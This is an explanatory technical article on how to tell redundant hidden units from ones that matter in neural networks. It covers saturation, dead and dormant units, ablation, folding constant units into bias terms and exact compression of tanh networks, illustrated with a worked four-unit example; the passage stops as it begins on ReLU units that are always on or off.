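# Saturated and causally inert hidden units: how to tell redundant neurons from ones that matter

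## Hidden units, bias terms and a small example network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of small computing elements. The elements in the layers between the input and the output are called hidden units, or neurons. Some hidden units in a trained network appear to contribute nothing. A unit is *saturated* when it operates where its response curve is nearly flat, so small changes in its input barely change its output. Such a unit often gives almost the same output on every input to the network. A unit is *causally inert* when a stated intervention on it, such as forcing its output to zero, has no effect on the network's output over a stated set of inputs. Neither finding is enough to show that a unit is redundant, because the rest of the network may depend on a saturated unit's nearly constant output, and a unit that is inert on one set of inputs may matter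 on another.

### What a hidden unit computes

A hidden unit takes in several numbers and gives out one. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the computation in two steps. First the unit multiplies each input by a *weight*, adds up the products, and adds one further number, the *bias*:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The result z is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies a fixed function g, the *activation function*, to z, and the output g(z) is its activation. In their worked example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and the bias is 0.5. The input (0.5, 0.6, 0.1) gives z = 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87, and the activation function, a sigmoid, turns 0.87 into 0.70.

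A weight sets how strongly, and in which direction, one input moves z. The bias adds the same amount to z whatever the input is. Jurafsky and Martin draw the bias as a weight on an extra input clamped at +1. Most of the reasoning about constant units relies on this equivalence between a bias and a weight on a constant input. A hidden unit that gives the same output on every input therefore acts as a bias for the next layer.

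In the standard design, each unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer and sends its own output to every unit in the next layer. The weights that the next layer applies to a unit's output are the unit's outgoing weights, and the unit affects the final result only through these weights.

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that hidden layers are called hidden because the training data specify what the output layer should produce for each example, but not what the inner layers should do. The learning algorithm determines what the inner layers do by adjusting weights and biases until the output fits. Since nobody assigns a hidden unit its function, researchers have to find out after training whether it has one.

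The same chapter shows why the curve g is needed. If g were a straight line, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear function, and linear functions fail at some very simple tasks, such as XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to XOR, by squared error, outputs 0.5 on all four possible inputs. Two hidden units with a bent activation function solve the task exactly. The first computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the second computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. The second unit gives 0 on every input except (1, 1), where it gives 1 and lowers the output from 2 to the correct 0.

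### Tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU

Kunc and Kléma (2024), in *Three Decades of Activations*, catalogue 400 activation functions. Three are enough to follow the argument about constant units.

| | Sigmoid, σ(z) | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | max(0, z) |
| Range of outputs | between 0 and 1 | between −1 and 1 | 0 and above |
| Output at z = −5, 0, 5 | 0.0067, 0.5, 0.9933 | −0.9999, 0, 0.9999 | 0, 0, 5 |
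| Slope at z = −5 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 0 |
| Slope at z = 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 to the left, 1 to the right |
| Slope at z = 5 | 0.0066 | 0.00018 | 1 |

The sigmoid and tanh are the same S-shaped curve at different scales, since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. Both are steepest at z = 0 and level off on either side. Jurafsky and Martin call an output saturated when z is so high that the output is extremely close to 1 and the slope is very close to 0. The output also saturates at the bottom of the curve, when z is very negative. Raising z by 0.1 raises a tanh unit's output by about 0.1 at z = 0, but by less than 0.00002 at z = 5.

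Saturation makes networks hard to train. The usual training methods change each weight in proportion to a product of slopes along the path from that weight to the output, so one slope near zero can leave the weight almost unchanged. For this reason *Deep Feedforward Networks* discourages sigmoid and tanh hidden units in ordinary layered networks and recommends ReLU, the rectified linear unit. Sigmoid and tanh remain more common in recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in as they process a sequence.

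ReLU is flat only for negative inputs, where it outputs 0, so a ReLU unit whose pre-activation stays negative adds nothing to the sums in the next layer. A tanh unit that stays on the flat part of its curve outputs nearly 1 or nearly −1. Its outgoing weights scale that output, so it adds a nearly constant amount to each sum, which can be large. A tanh network is therefore a better example of constant units, although ReLU is more common in practice.

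### Recording a unit and ablating it

One of the two basic ways to find out what a hidden unit does is to *record* it, which means running the network on a collection of inputs and writing down the unit's output for each one. The recorded outputs have an average, a minimum and a maximum, and may show a visible relation to the inputs. They describe the unit only on those inputs and don't show what later layers do with its output.

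To *ablate* a unit, researchers replace its output with a value that carries no information about the current input, run the network again with everything else unchanged, and compare the results. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues clamped a unit's activity to a fixed value, leaving the weights unchanged, and measured how far the network's performance fell. The idea comes from biology, where the experiment is much harder than in an artificial network, which needs just one more pass over the data. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty of ablating single neurons in living tissue to technical constraints, which newer methods of stimulating chosen cells with light may ease.

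*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) trained 20 networks from different random starting points and ablated the 20 units in each network's first hidden layer one at a time, 400 units in all. It then looked for a property of the units that correlated with the loss of accuracy. In general, the more a unit's incoming weights had changed during training, the more accuracy the network lost without that unit.

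*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes two ways to measure the effect of an ablation: look for a drop in performance, or look more generally for a large change in the output. The two can give different results, because a classifier that reports only whether a number is positive gives the same answer at 1.5 as at 0.2, so an ablation can change the number a lot without reducing accuracy.

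The same paper treats a large drop as a sign that the unit matters by itself. A small drop is harder to interpret, because another unit may be supplying the same signal. Checking for that requires ablating pairs or larger groups of units, and the number of possible experiments grows quickly with group size. A layer of 1,000 units allows 1,000 single ablations, 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples.

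### Two puzzling units

Suppose a unit outputs 0.9999 on each of ten thousand recorded inputs. Its output evidently carries no information about which input the network received. But it may still add a constant, as a bias does, without which the next layer's sums would be wrong. If so, deleting the unit without changing anything else would damage the network.

Now suppose that a second unit's activation varies widely across inputs, but ablating it changes none of the network's ten thousand classifications. It may be that nothing after the unit uses its output. Another unit may supply enough of the same signal to keep the answers right, in which case ablating both could do serious damage. Or the unit may be necessary for a kind of input that the ten thousand did not include. The ablation result is the same in all three cases, but deleting the unit is clearly safe only in the first.

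Anyone shrinking a network has to tell these possibilities apart. Engineers prune networks, removing weights or whole units, largely to run them on devices with little memory or computing power. Removing too little leaves the network larger than necessary, and removing the wrong unit breaks it, possibly in a way that shows up only after the network is in use. Someone explaining a network faces a similar problem. They would be wrong to assign a role to a unit that responds strongly to the input if nothing downstream uses the response, or to leave out a flat unit if the output depends on its level.

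The question dates from the late 1980s. In their 1988 paper *Neural Net Pruning*, Sietsma and Dow proposed training a network larger than the problem required and then pruning it, using rules to find units that were constant or duplicated others. They reported that the smaller network performed as well as the original or better, and they thought the procedure gave some insight into how a network works.

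At about the same time, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, asked of any unit, "how well does the network do with the unit versus without it?", and devised a way to estimate the answer with little computation. They also observed that a unit with more or less constant activity could be replaced by a bias on the units it feeds. In their simulations, they could often remove a hidden unit, with no further training, and performance stayed above the level they required. This surprised them, because conventional wisdom held that a network with spare hidden units would memorise its training examples and use every unit.

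One of Mozer and Smolensky's examples shows that a hidden unit can matter even when removing it reduces accuracy only slightly. The network has four on/off inputs, A to D, and should switch its output on when A and B are both on, and also when all four inputs are off. With two hidden units, training produces one unit for the rule and one for the exception. Without the exception unit, the network still gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right, and a test that left out the all-off input would miss the unit's effect. Removing the unit may still be a good trade if the goal is to explain the network. Mozer and Smolensky say that one may prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them.

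### A network with four hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand contains both puzzles:

f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(x) + 2·tanh(5 − x) + 0·tanh(3x) − 2

It has one input, x, which takes values between −1 and 1, all equally likely. The four tanh terms are hidden units, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The numbers in front of them are their outgoing weights, and the −2 at the end is the output bias. *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks* studies pruning in networks of this form, a weighted sum of tanh units minus a threshold, which is a bias with its sign reversed. The sign of f(x) is the network's prediction of whether x is positive or negative.

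| Unit | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Output at x = −1 | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.762 | 0 | 0.762 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 0.99999 | 0.99991 | 0.99933 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.995 | 0 | 0.995 |

At x = 1 the output is 0.762 + 0.762 + 1.999 + 0 − 2, or about 1.52, and at x = −1 it is about −1.52. Both signs are correct. However, f(0) is −0.00018 rather than 0, and f does not turn positive until x reaches about 0.00009, so the network mislabels about one input in 22,000.

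Units 1 and 2 are copies with the same incoming weight, bias and outgoing weight, so no one could distinguish them by recording their activity.

Unit 3 is saturated. Its pre-activation, 5 − x, falls from 6 to 4 as x goes from −1 to 1. Tanh is nearly flat over that range, so the unit's output changes by less than 0.0007. Its outgoing weight of 2 still makes it a large term in the sum, almost exactly 2 at every x, but the output bias of −2 almost exactly cancels it.

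Unit 4's output varies the most, over a range of 1.99, compared with 1.52 for units 1 and 2. But its outgoing weight is zero, so it adds nothing to f at any x.

When the units are ranked by how much their outputs vary, unit 4 comes first and unit 3 last. Ranking them by the size of their outgoing weights exactly reverses the order. Units 1 and 2 are in the middle of both rankings, but they produce nearly all of the change in f between x = −1 and x = 1.

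## Saturated, dead, dormant and constant units

Researchers use four main words for hidden units that seem to do little: saturated, constant, dead and dormant. These properties overlap, and whether a unit has one depends on the set of inputs considered.

- A unit is *saturated* on an input if its pre-activation z lies where the activation function g is nearly flat, so that the slope g′(z) is close to 0.
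- A unit is *constant* on a set of inputs if it gives the same output on all of them, or outputs that differ by less than a stated tolerance.
- A unit is *dead* on a set of inputs if it outputs 0 on all of them.
- A unit is *dormant* on a set of inputs if its average absolute output is below a chosen fraction of the average for its layer.

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Lillo and Cheney, 2025) defines "nearly flat" numerically, counting a unit as saturated when the absolute value of its slope is below 0.001. This threshold gives the following flat regions for common activation functions.

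| Activation function | Formula | Flat region |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z) | z below −6.91 or above 6.91 |
| Tanh | tanh(z) | z below −4.15 or above 4.15 |
| ReLU | max(0, z) | all negative z |
| Leaky ReLU | z if positive, otherwise 0.1z | none |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | z below about −3.8 |
| SiLU | z·σ(z) | z below about −9 |

GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU. Each multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution). For negative z, their curves dip slightly below 0, then return towards 0 as z becomes more negative. The table omits the single point at the bottom of each dip where the curve is also flat.

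By this rule, unit 3 of the example network, tanh(5 − x), is saturated on about 93% of its inputs. On the rest, where x is above 0.853, the pre-activation is below 4.15 and the slope is slightly too steep to qualify, although the output barely changes there either.

### Units that fit one definition and not another

A unit that computes tanh(10x), where x is −1 or 1 with equal probability, is saturated on every input because its pre-activation is always −10 or 10, where the slope of tanh is about 0.000000008. Its output still switches between about −1 and 1, so it identifies the input exactly and carries one bit, the information in the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. Small changes in input barely affect a saturated unit's output, but a change that moves the pre-activation from one flat region to the other reverses it.

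The example network could use such a unit. With x between −1 and 1, tanh(1000x) is saturated on 99.6% of inputs. Its sign always matches the sign of x, which the network is supposed to predict, so it could replace the other four units.

A ReLU unit that is always on is neither saturated nor constant. For x between −1 and 1, for example, max(0, x + 2) equals x + 2, so its slope is 1 and its output follows the input. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, points out that such a unit acts as a linear element on the sample. Under some conditions this allows its exact removal, as the section on bias terms explains.

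A unit can also be constant without being saturated. If a tanh unit has an incoming weight of 0 and a bias of 0.5, no input reaches it, so it outputs 0.462 whatever x is. The slope of tanh at that point is 0.79. If the bias is also 0, the unit outputs 0 on every input and is dead, even though tanh is steepest at 0.

| Unit, for x between −1 and 1 | Share of inputs on which it is saturated | Constant? | Dead? |
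|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(1000x) | 99.6% | no | no |
| tanh(5 − x) | 93% | nearly | no |
| max(0, x + 2) | 0% | no | no |
| tanh(0·x + 0.5) | 0% | yes | no |
| tanh(0·x + 0) | 0% | yes | yes |
| max(0, x − 2) | 100% | yes | yes |

Saturation, constancy and death coincide only in the last row. ReLU outputs exactly 0 throughout its flat region, so a ReLU unit that is saturated on every input is also dead. Much of the literature is about ReLU networks, which may be why writers sometimes use the words interchangeably.

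### Four measurements

Each property has a matching measurement. Take a sample of N inputs, and write z for a unit's pre-activation and h for its output.

The *saturated share* is the number of inputs with |g′(z)| < 0.001, divided by N.

The *zero share* is the fraction of the N inputs for which h = 0. A unit with a zero share of 1 is dead on the sample. For ReLU units, Kutomanov uses the equivalent test that z is never positive. Kutomanov also suggests that a large proportion of dead units may indicate a training problem or an unrepresentative sample.

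The *variance* is the average squared distance of h from its own mean:

variance = (1/N) · Σ (h − mean of h)²

A constant unit has a variance of 0, or close to it.

The *dormant score* comes from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. For unit i in a layer of H units, the score is

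sᵢ = (mean of |hᵢ|) / ((1/H) · Σₖ mean of |hₖ|)

The denominator is the layer's average, which makes scores comparable between layers with different typical outputs. The paper describes the scores as adding up to 1 within a layer, but the formula makes them average 1, so a unit with a score of 0.1 has a tenth of the layer's average output. Sokar and colleagues call a unit τ-dormant if its score is at most τ. They used τ = 0 to study how dormancy develops. At this threshold, a ReLU unit is dormant exactly when it is dead. In their method for repairing dormant units, they mostly used τ = 0.1 because it worked better than 0 or 0.025.

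### How units get stuck

A unit in a flat region of its activation function tends to stay there, because a slope near zero slows training. If a ReLU unit's pre-activation z is negative on every training input, its slope is always 0, so the error never changes the unit's weights or bias. For a tanh unit at z = 5, plain gradient descent moves the incoming weights more than 5,000 times more slowly than at z = 0, other things being equal.

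A training step that is too large can leave a unit dead, as Norton (2026) explains in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. Adam, a common training method, limits each weight's change per step to roughly the learning rate, a number chosen before training. If all of a unit's weight changes push z in the same direction, z shifts by roughly the learning rate times the number of inputs, for inputs of size about 1. With a learning rate of 0.00025, z shifts by about 0.016 per step for a unit with 64 inputs and by about 0.78 for a unit with 3,136. A few such steps in the wrong direction can push the larger unit's z below 0 on every input.

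Inputs that lie far from zero can do the same. Split each input vector x into the mean μ of all the inputs and a deviation d, which differs from example to example. Then

z = w·μ + w·d + b

The term w·μ is the same for every example. If the weights start as independent random numbers centred on 0, the typical sizes of w·μ and w·d are in the ratio

offset = (length of μ) / √(sum of the variances of the inputs)

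When this *offset* is large, w·μ outweighs w·d, and z has the same sign on nearly every example. With no bias, about half of the units start out on for nearly all examples, and the rest start out off for nearly all of them. A large offset also makes each training step riskier, because all the examples share μ and a change in the weights therefore moves z in the same direction on all of them.

### Units that die after a frozen encoder

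Norton tested the effect of the offset by changing it. The main experiments use agents that learn to play Atari games. The first part of each agent's network, the encoder, uses fixed random weights to turn four successive screens into 3,136 numbers. These numbers go to a layer of 64 ReLU units, which does learn. Since the layer's inputs are fixed in advance, Norton could measure their offset, alter it, and count the units still alive after 50 million steps of play. Under the study's main rule, a unit is alive if its pre-activation is positive on at least 1% of a saved set of screens.

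The largest effect was in Pong, where most of the screen is a bright background that never changes. Norton trained agents with six random encoders, once on ordinary screens and once on screens with the average screen subtracted. The subtraction lowered the offset from 22.94–32.56 to 0.691–0.764, and the number of live units rose from 3–6 to 59–63.

Subtracting a screen also changes the encoder's input, so as a check, Norton left the screens alone and added a fixed offset vector to the encoder's output. Agents ended with 56 to 63 live units when the offset was lowered and 2 or 3 when it was raised. Raising the offset also killed units in Breakout and Space Invaders.

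These comparisons mostly rest on one run per encoder and setting. Three runs of the same Breakout encoder differed by up to 7 live units, so chance could explain the small differences but not the one in Pong. A more serious problem is that changing the offset in the agents also changed the size of the inputs, and larger inputs let each training step move z further.

An experiment on sparse autoencoders avoids this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a one-hidden-layer network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activations from a small number of active units. Norton trained some on activations from GPT-2, a small language model, and raised the offset while holding the size of the inputs fixed. With the mean removed, no units were dead after training. The median dead fraction over five runs was 0.2% at the original offset of 0.904, 22.8% at twice that offset, 83.7% at four times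 and 99.1% at eight times. At the two highest offsets, most of the units that ended up dead were alive when training began, and most were dead within 50 training steps. Holding the input size fixed also strengthened the penalty that keeps few units active, relative to the varying part of the input. When Norton corrected for this, the dead fraction still rose overall, though not with every increase in offset.

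The evidence for large steps is weaker. In Breakout, the layer whose units have 3,136 inputs lost a median of 75% of its units, while the next layer, whose units have 64 inputs, lost 27%. Norton notes that another theory also predicts a greater loss in the first of these layers. Dividing that layer's learning rate by 49 kept 36 to 46 of its units alive, compared with 9 to 26 at the usual rate, but the agents scored lower, possibly because the smaller rate slowed their learning.

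The number of live units also doesn't reliably indicate how well an agent plays. In Pong, agents given screens with the average screen subtracted scored 18 out of 21 within 5 million steps, while those given ordinary screens never reached that score in 50 million. In Breakout, the same subtraction left more units alive without clearly improving the average score. In an earlier study by Norton, Pong agents with only 3 to 8 live units played at expert level after much longer training.

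### Whether a unit can recover

A dead ReLU unit gets no training signal of its own, but its inputs can change if earlier layers are still learning. Norton also trained agents whose encoders did learn. In Pong, the layer after the encoder fell to between 16 and 23 live units within about the first 500,000 steps, and ended with 63 or 64. The offset fell from above 23 to below 0.5 over the same runs. Norton didn't test whether the falling offset caused the recovery.

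Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in game-playing agents grew throughout training, and that units that became dormant mostly stayed dormant. Removing these units during training did not affect the agents' performance. The cause seems to be that an agent's training targets keep changing, because they depend partly on its own estimates. When the researchers trained an image classifier with fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time, but when they shuffled the labels during training, the number jumped at each shuffle.

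ReDo periodically gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so that the unit can start learning again. If the unit's output was exactly 0 on every input, this reset doesn't change the network's output.

A saturated tanh unit can in principle recover without help, because its slope never reaches 0. In practice, 32-bit arithmetic rounds tanh(z) to exactly 1 once z is above about 9, and the computed slope is then 0. Lillo and Cheney tested recovery in image classifiers by multiplying every pre-activation by a factor between 0.25 and 2 for one pass over the training data, then removing the factor. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units failed to recover from the resulting saturation in about half of the runs, compared with about 13% for networks with leaky ReLU or one of its variants, which keep some slope on the negative side. Recovery, when it happened,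 usually took about one pass over the data.

A unit can also stop learning while its output stays large and variable. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, studied teams of agents that learn to cooperate. They divided the size of each unit's gradient (the training signal for its incoming weights) by the size of those weights and averaged the result over time. They call a unit stagnant if this average is below a quarter of its layer's mean. Stagnant units tended to stay stagnant, and their numbers rose and fell differently from those of dormant units. ReDo, which uses only unit outputs, did not fix them. Stagnation describes how a unit changes during training, so a stagnant unit may still be essential to the finished network.

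### Dead neurons in language models

Researchers usually call the hidden units in a large language model's *feed-forward* layers neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted dead neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly 0 or active. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from sources that included Wikipedia, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never became active.

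Almost all the dead neurons were in the first half of each network, and larger models had more of them. The exception was the 350-million-parameter model, which had none. Voita and colleagues suspected this was because it applies normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, after each block rather than before it.

The paper also raises the possibility that some of the neurons respond to patterns so rare that even this collection did not contain them. Its other results make that plausible. The largest model had 5,351 neurons that responded to just a few tokens, usually variants of one word. Some neurons were active only at the first few token positions, whatever the text, so skipping those positions would have made them look dead.

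These figures describe an older kind of model. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced ReLU and GELU in language models. The most common kind, SwiGLU, appears in the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral models. Each SwiGLU unit computes two different weighted sums of its inputs, u and v, and outputs

u · SiLU(v)

The second factor is close to 0 when v is very negative and close to v when v is large, so it acts as a gate. The output is exactly 0 only if one of the factors is 0, which hardly ever happens. The table of flat regions doesn't apply directly either, because the output depends on both u and v, and a large u can offset a nearly closed gate.

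A count of dead neurons in a smooth or gated model therefore needs a threshold. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) defines a neuron as dead if its output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on the whole dataset. This is much looser than OPT's exact zeros. A GELU neuron meets the definition if its pre-activation always stays below about −1.5, even though its output can still change with the input.

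Small negative outputs can matter. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, selected a few neurons in models with smooth activation functions and set only their negative pre-activations to 0. This change, which would have no effect in a ReLU network, substantially worsened the models' predictions of text and sharply lowered their scores on two grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons of other kinds left the grammar scores largely intact. The selected neurons were unusual, with outputs distributed very differently from a bell curve, so the result doesn't show that small negative outputs matter in every neuron.

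Some newer models still have neurons that look dead. *Aurora* (2026), a paper on a training method, examined the openly available model Rnj-1 using thresholds on output size and on a quantity it calls leverage. Many neurons in the early layers counted as dead, but after layer ten fewer than 0.1% did. More than 99% of the dead neurons were dead on all four datasets tested, which covered code, mathematics and ordinary text, so an unlucky choice of text is less likely to explain them. Dead neurons in OPT were also concentrated in the early layers, but the two counts use different definitions, so their percentages are not comparable.

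### What the measurements leave out about later layers

None of the four measurements uses a unit's outgoing weights. The table below gives the measurements for the example network, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1. It omits the zero share, which is 0 for every unit.

| Unit | What it adds to f | Saturated share | Variance | Dormant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | half of nearly all the change in f | 0% | 0.238 | 0.66 |
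| 2 | half of nearly all the change in f | 0% | 0.238 | 0.66 |
| 3 | a nearly constant 2 | 93% | 0.00000003 | 1.52 |
| 4 | nothing | 0% | 0.668 | 1.17 |

Removing the units with the lowest dormant scores would remove units 1 and 2, and the network could then no longer tell positive inputs from negative ones. Unit 3 has the highest score despite being nearly constant, because the score depends on the average size of the output and ignores whether the output changes. Variance correctly identifies unit 3 as constant, but it ranks unit 4 highest even though the network doesn't use it. The saturated share doesn't separate unit 3 from a unit such as tanh(1000x), which could replace the whole network.

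Dormant scores and variances also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 0.01 and its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it makes the unit's variance 10,000 times smaller and, in a large layer, its dormant score about 100 times smaller. A unit well above the threshold can become dormant this way with no change in its influence. Sokar and colleagues accept that units with low outputs could in theory affect what the network computes, but expect their impact to be smaller than that of high-output units.

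A unit with a zero share of 1 is dead on the sample. It adds 0 to every sum in the next layer, whatever its outgoing weights are, so deleting it changes nothing on those inputs. It may still become active on other inputs.

A zero share below 1 shows only that the unit is sometimes on. To test whether the agents used the units counted as alive, Norton set chosen units to 0 and had the agents play again. If the live units are the ones that matter, the score should collapse without them and stay about the same without the dead ones. The first Breakout agents passed this check and the Space Invaders agents barely passed, but the check failed in three other experiments. Norton did not run it on the Pong agents, so it is unknown how many of their 59 to 63 live units they need to play.

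## When a constant unit can be replaced by a bias term

Sietsma and Dow pruned networks using two main rules. They deleted any unit that gave the same output on every training example and adjusted the thresholds of the units it fed. They also combined units whose outputs were always identical or opposite into one. Both rules leave the next layer's sums unchanged. Applying them takes some judgement, because real sigmoid units are almost never exactly constant or alike.

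### Folding a unit into the next layer's biases

Unit j in the next layer has the pre-activation

zⱼ = bⱼ + wⱼ₁h₁ + wⱼ₂h₂ + … + wⱼₙhₙ

where hᵢ is the output of unit i and wⱼᵢ is the weight from i to j. Suppose unit k outputs the same number c on every input. Its term in the sum is always wⱼₖ·c, so adding that number to the bias has the same effect as keeping the unit:

new bⱼ = bⱼ + wⱼₖ·c

Once every unit that k feeds has this correction, deleting k leaves the network's output exactly the same. This is called folding the unit into the bias. A dead unit has c = 0 and needs no correction.

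Two identical units can be combined by deleting one and adding its outgoing weights to the other's. For opposite units, the arithmetic depends on the activation function. Opposite tanh units satisfy h₂ = −h₁, so deleting h₂ requires subtracting its outgoing weights from those of h₁. Opposite on/off units satisfy h₂ = 1 − h₁, so w₂h₂ = w₂ − w₂h₁. Deleting h₂ then requires the same subtraction, plus adding w₂ to the bias in the next layer.

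If unit k is only nearly constant, folding it into the bias as a constant c leaves an error in zⱼ equal to wⱼₖ times the difference between the unit's output and c. Setting c to the unit's mean output minimizes the mean squared error, which is then wⱼₖ² times the unit's variance.

Unit 3 of the example network, tanh(5 − x), has a mean output of 0.99984 for x between −1 and 1, and its outgoing weight is 2. Folding the unit into the output bias changes that bias from −2 to −2 + 2 × 0.99984, or about −0.0003. The error is largest at x = 1, where the unit outputs 0.99933 and folding changes the network's output by only about 0.001. Deleting the unit without correcting the bias would lower the output by almost 2, and the network would label every input negative. The error is small only for this range of x, because the unit leaves its flat region when x is larger.

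The mean isn't the best constant for every purpose. After the mean is folded into the bias, the network mislabels about one input in 12,000, compared with one in 22,000 before. Using c = 1 instead would set the output bias to exactly 0 and remove all the mistakes, but it would increase the average squared error.

### When a tanh network can lose a unit exactly

Folding unit 3 changes the function slightly. In 1992 Sussmann proved exactly when a tanh network with one hidden layer can lose a unit with no change at all. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, builds on this result. For a network with one input, write

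f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ·tanh(wᵢx + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is unit i's outgoing weight, wᵢ its incoming weight, bᵢ its bias, and d the output bias. A smaller network can compute the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds.

| Condition | How to remove unit i |
|---|---|
| aᵢ = 0 | delete it |
| wᵢ = 0 | delete it and add aᵢ·tanh(bᵢ) to d |
| wᵢ = wⱼ and bᵢ = bⱼ for another unit j | delete it and add aᵢ to aⱼ |
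| wᵢ = −wⱼ and bᵢ = −bⱼ for another unit j | delete it and subtract aᵢ from aⱼ |

The second row is exact folding, and the last two are Sietsma and Dow's rule for identical and opposite units. Farrugia-Roberts notes that the first three conditions apply to any activation function. The fourth relies on tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

In the example network, unit 4 meets the first condition, and units 1 and 2 meet the third. Removing unit 4 and merging the other two leaves

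f(x) = 2·tanh(x) + 2·tanh(5 − x) − 2

Unit 3 has an outgoing weight of 2, an incoming weight of −1 and a bias of 5, so it meets none of the conditions. No tanh network with a single hidden unit computes this function.

A saturated unit with a non-zero incoming weight cannot meet the second condition. However large its bias, its output runs from −1 to 1 as x ranges over the real numbers. The unit still fails the condition if x is restricted to the range from −1 to 1. Functions built from tanh are analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and two analytic functions that agree on any interval agree everywhere. If a smaller network matched f exactly between −1 and 1, it would therefore match f for every x, which Sussmann's theorem rules out.

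Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that finds the smallest equivalent network. It folds units with zero incoming weight into the output bias, merges units whose incoming weights and biases are identical or opposite, and then deletes any merged unit whose outgoing weight is 0. Deletion has to come last because merging two units with outgoing weights of 3 and −3 can produce a weight of 0. The number of units left is the network's *rank*, which is 2 for the example. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of units, since sorting the units by incoming weight and bias puts mergeable units next to each other.

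*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023), a companion paper, describes how to remove a constant unit gradually. The unit's outgoing weight shrinks to 0 while the output bias changes to compensate, so the function stays the same at every step. The size of a constant unit's outgoing weight is therefore little evidence of the unit's importance by itself, because a network could compute the same function with any share of that constant in the bias instead.

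### How hard it is to measure closeness

Very few networks meet any of the four conditions exactly. If the weights were random real numbers, a network would have probability 0 of meeting even one condition. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it may favour networks that meet them, but trained networks probably come close to the conditions without meeting them exactly.

Farrugia-Roberts measures this closeness by the *proximate rank*, the lowest rank a network can reach when each weight and bias changes by at most a chosen ε. If the proximate rank is low, a smaller network computes a similar function, because small changes in weights change the function only slightly.

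Computing the rank is quick, but computing the proximate rank is NP-hard, because even deciding whether it is below a given number is NP-complete. A method that always decided this quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The difficulty is choosing which units to merge. Each unit can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its incoming weight and bias. A group of units can be merged if a single square extending ε in each direction from its centre covers all their points, so the task includes covering many points with as few squares as possible. Farrugia-Roberts shows how to arrange the points so that finding the smallest cover would solve a Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

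A simpler, greedy method takes the units in order and puts each into an existing group if it lies within ε of that group's first member. It is fast but can miss a merger. For example, if two units have the same bias, incoming weights of 1.0 and 1.3, and ε = 0.2, both could move to 1.15 and merge, but the greedy method keeps them apart because they differ by 0.3. The method can overestimate the rank but never underestimates it, so a low rank is reliable evidence that the network is compressible, but a high rank is not evidence against this.

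The proof concerns the worst case and uses networks built to be difficult. Farrugia-Roberts notes that simple methods often work well on other NP-complete problems, but leaves open whether trained networks are hard cases.

Saturated units pose a more basic problem, as the example network shows. Its proximate rank stays at 2 while ε is below 1. At ε = 1, the incoming weight of unit 3 can change from −1 to 0, but the incoming weights of units 1 and 2 can also change to 0, which makes the whole network constant. No value of ε therefore identifies unit 3 as the nearly removable one. Unit 3's output is nearly constant only on a limited range of inputs, and its weights are not close to meeting any of Sussmann's conditions. Farrugia-Roberts acknowledges this limitation, noting that practical compression often needs the function to stay similar only on certain inputs.

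### ReLU units that are always off or always on

ReLU is exactly 0 for all negative values, so a ReLU unit can be exactly constant over a limited range of inputs even if its incoming weights are not 0. It is hard to prove that the unit is constant for every possible input in that range, rather than just for a sample.

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) gives an algorithm, LEO, that does this when the inputs are bounded. In MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, each of the 784 pixels has a value between 0 and 1. LEO searches for each unit's highest and lowest pre-activation over all possible images with pixels in that range. A unit is *stably inactive* (always off) if its highest pre-activation is below 0, and *stably active* (always on) if its lowest is above 0.

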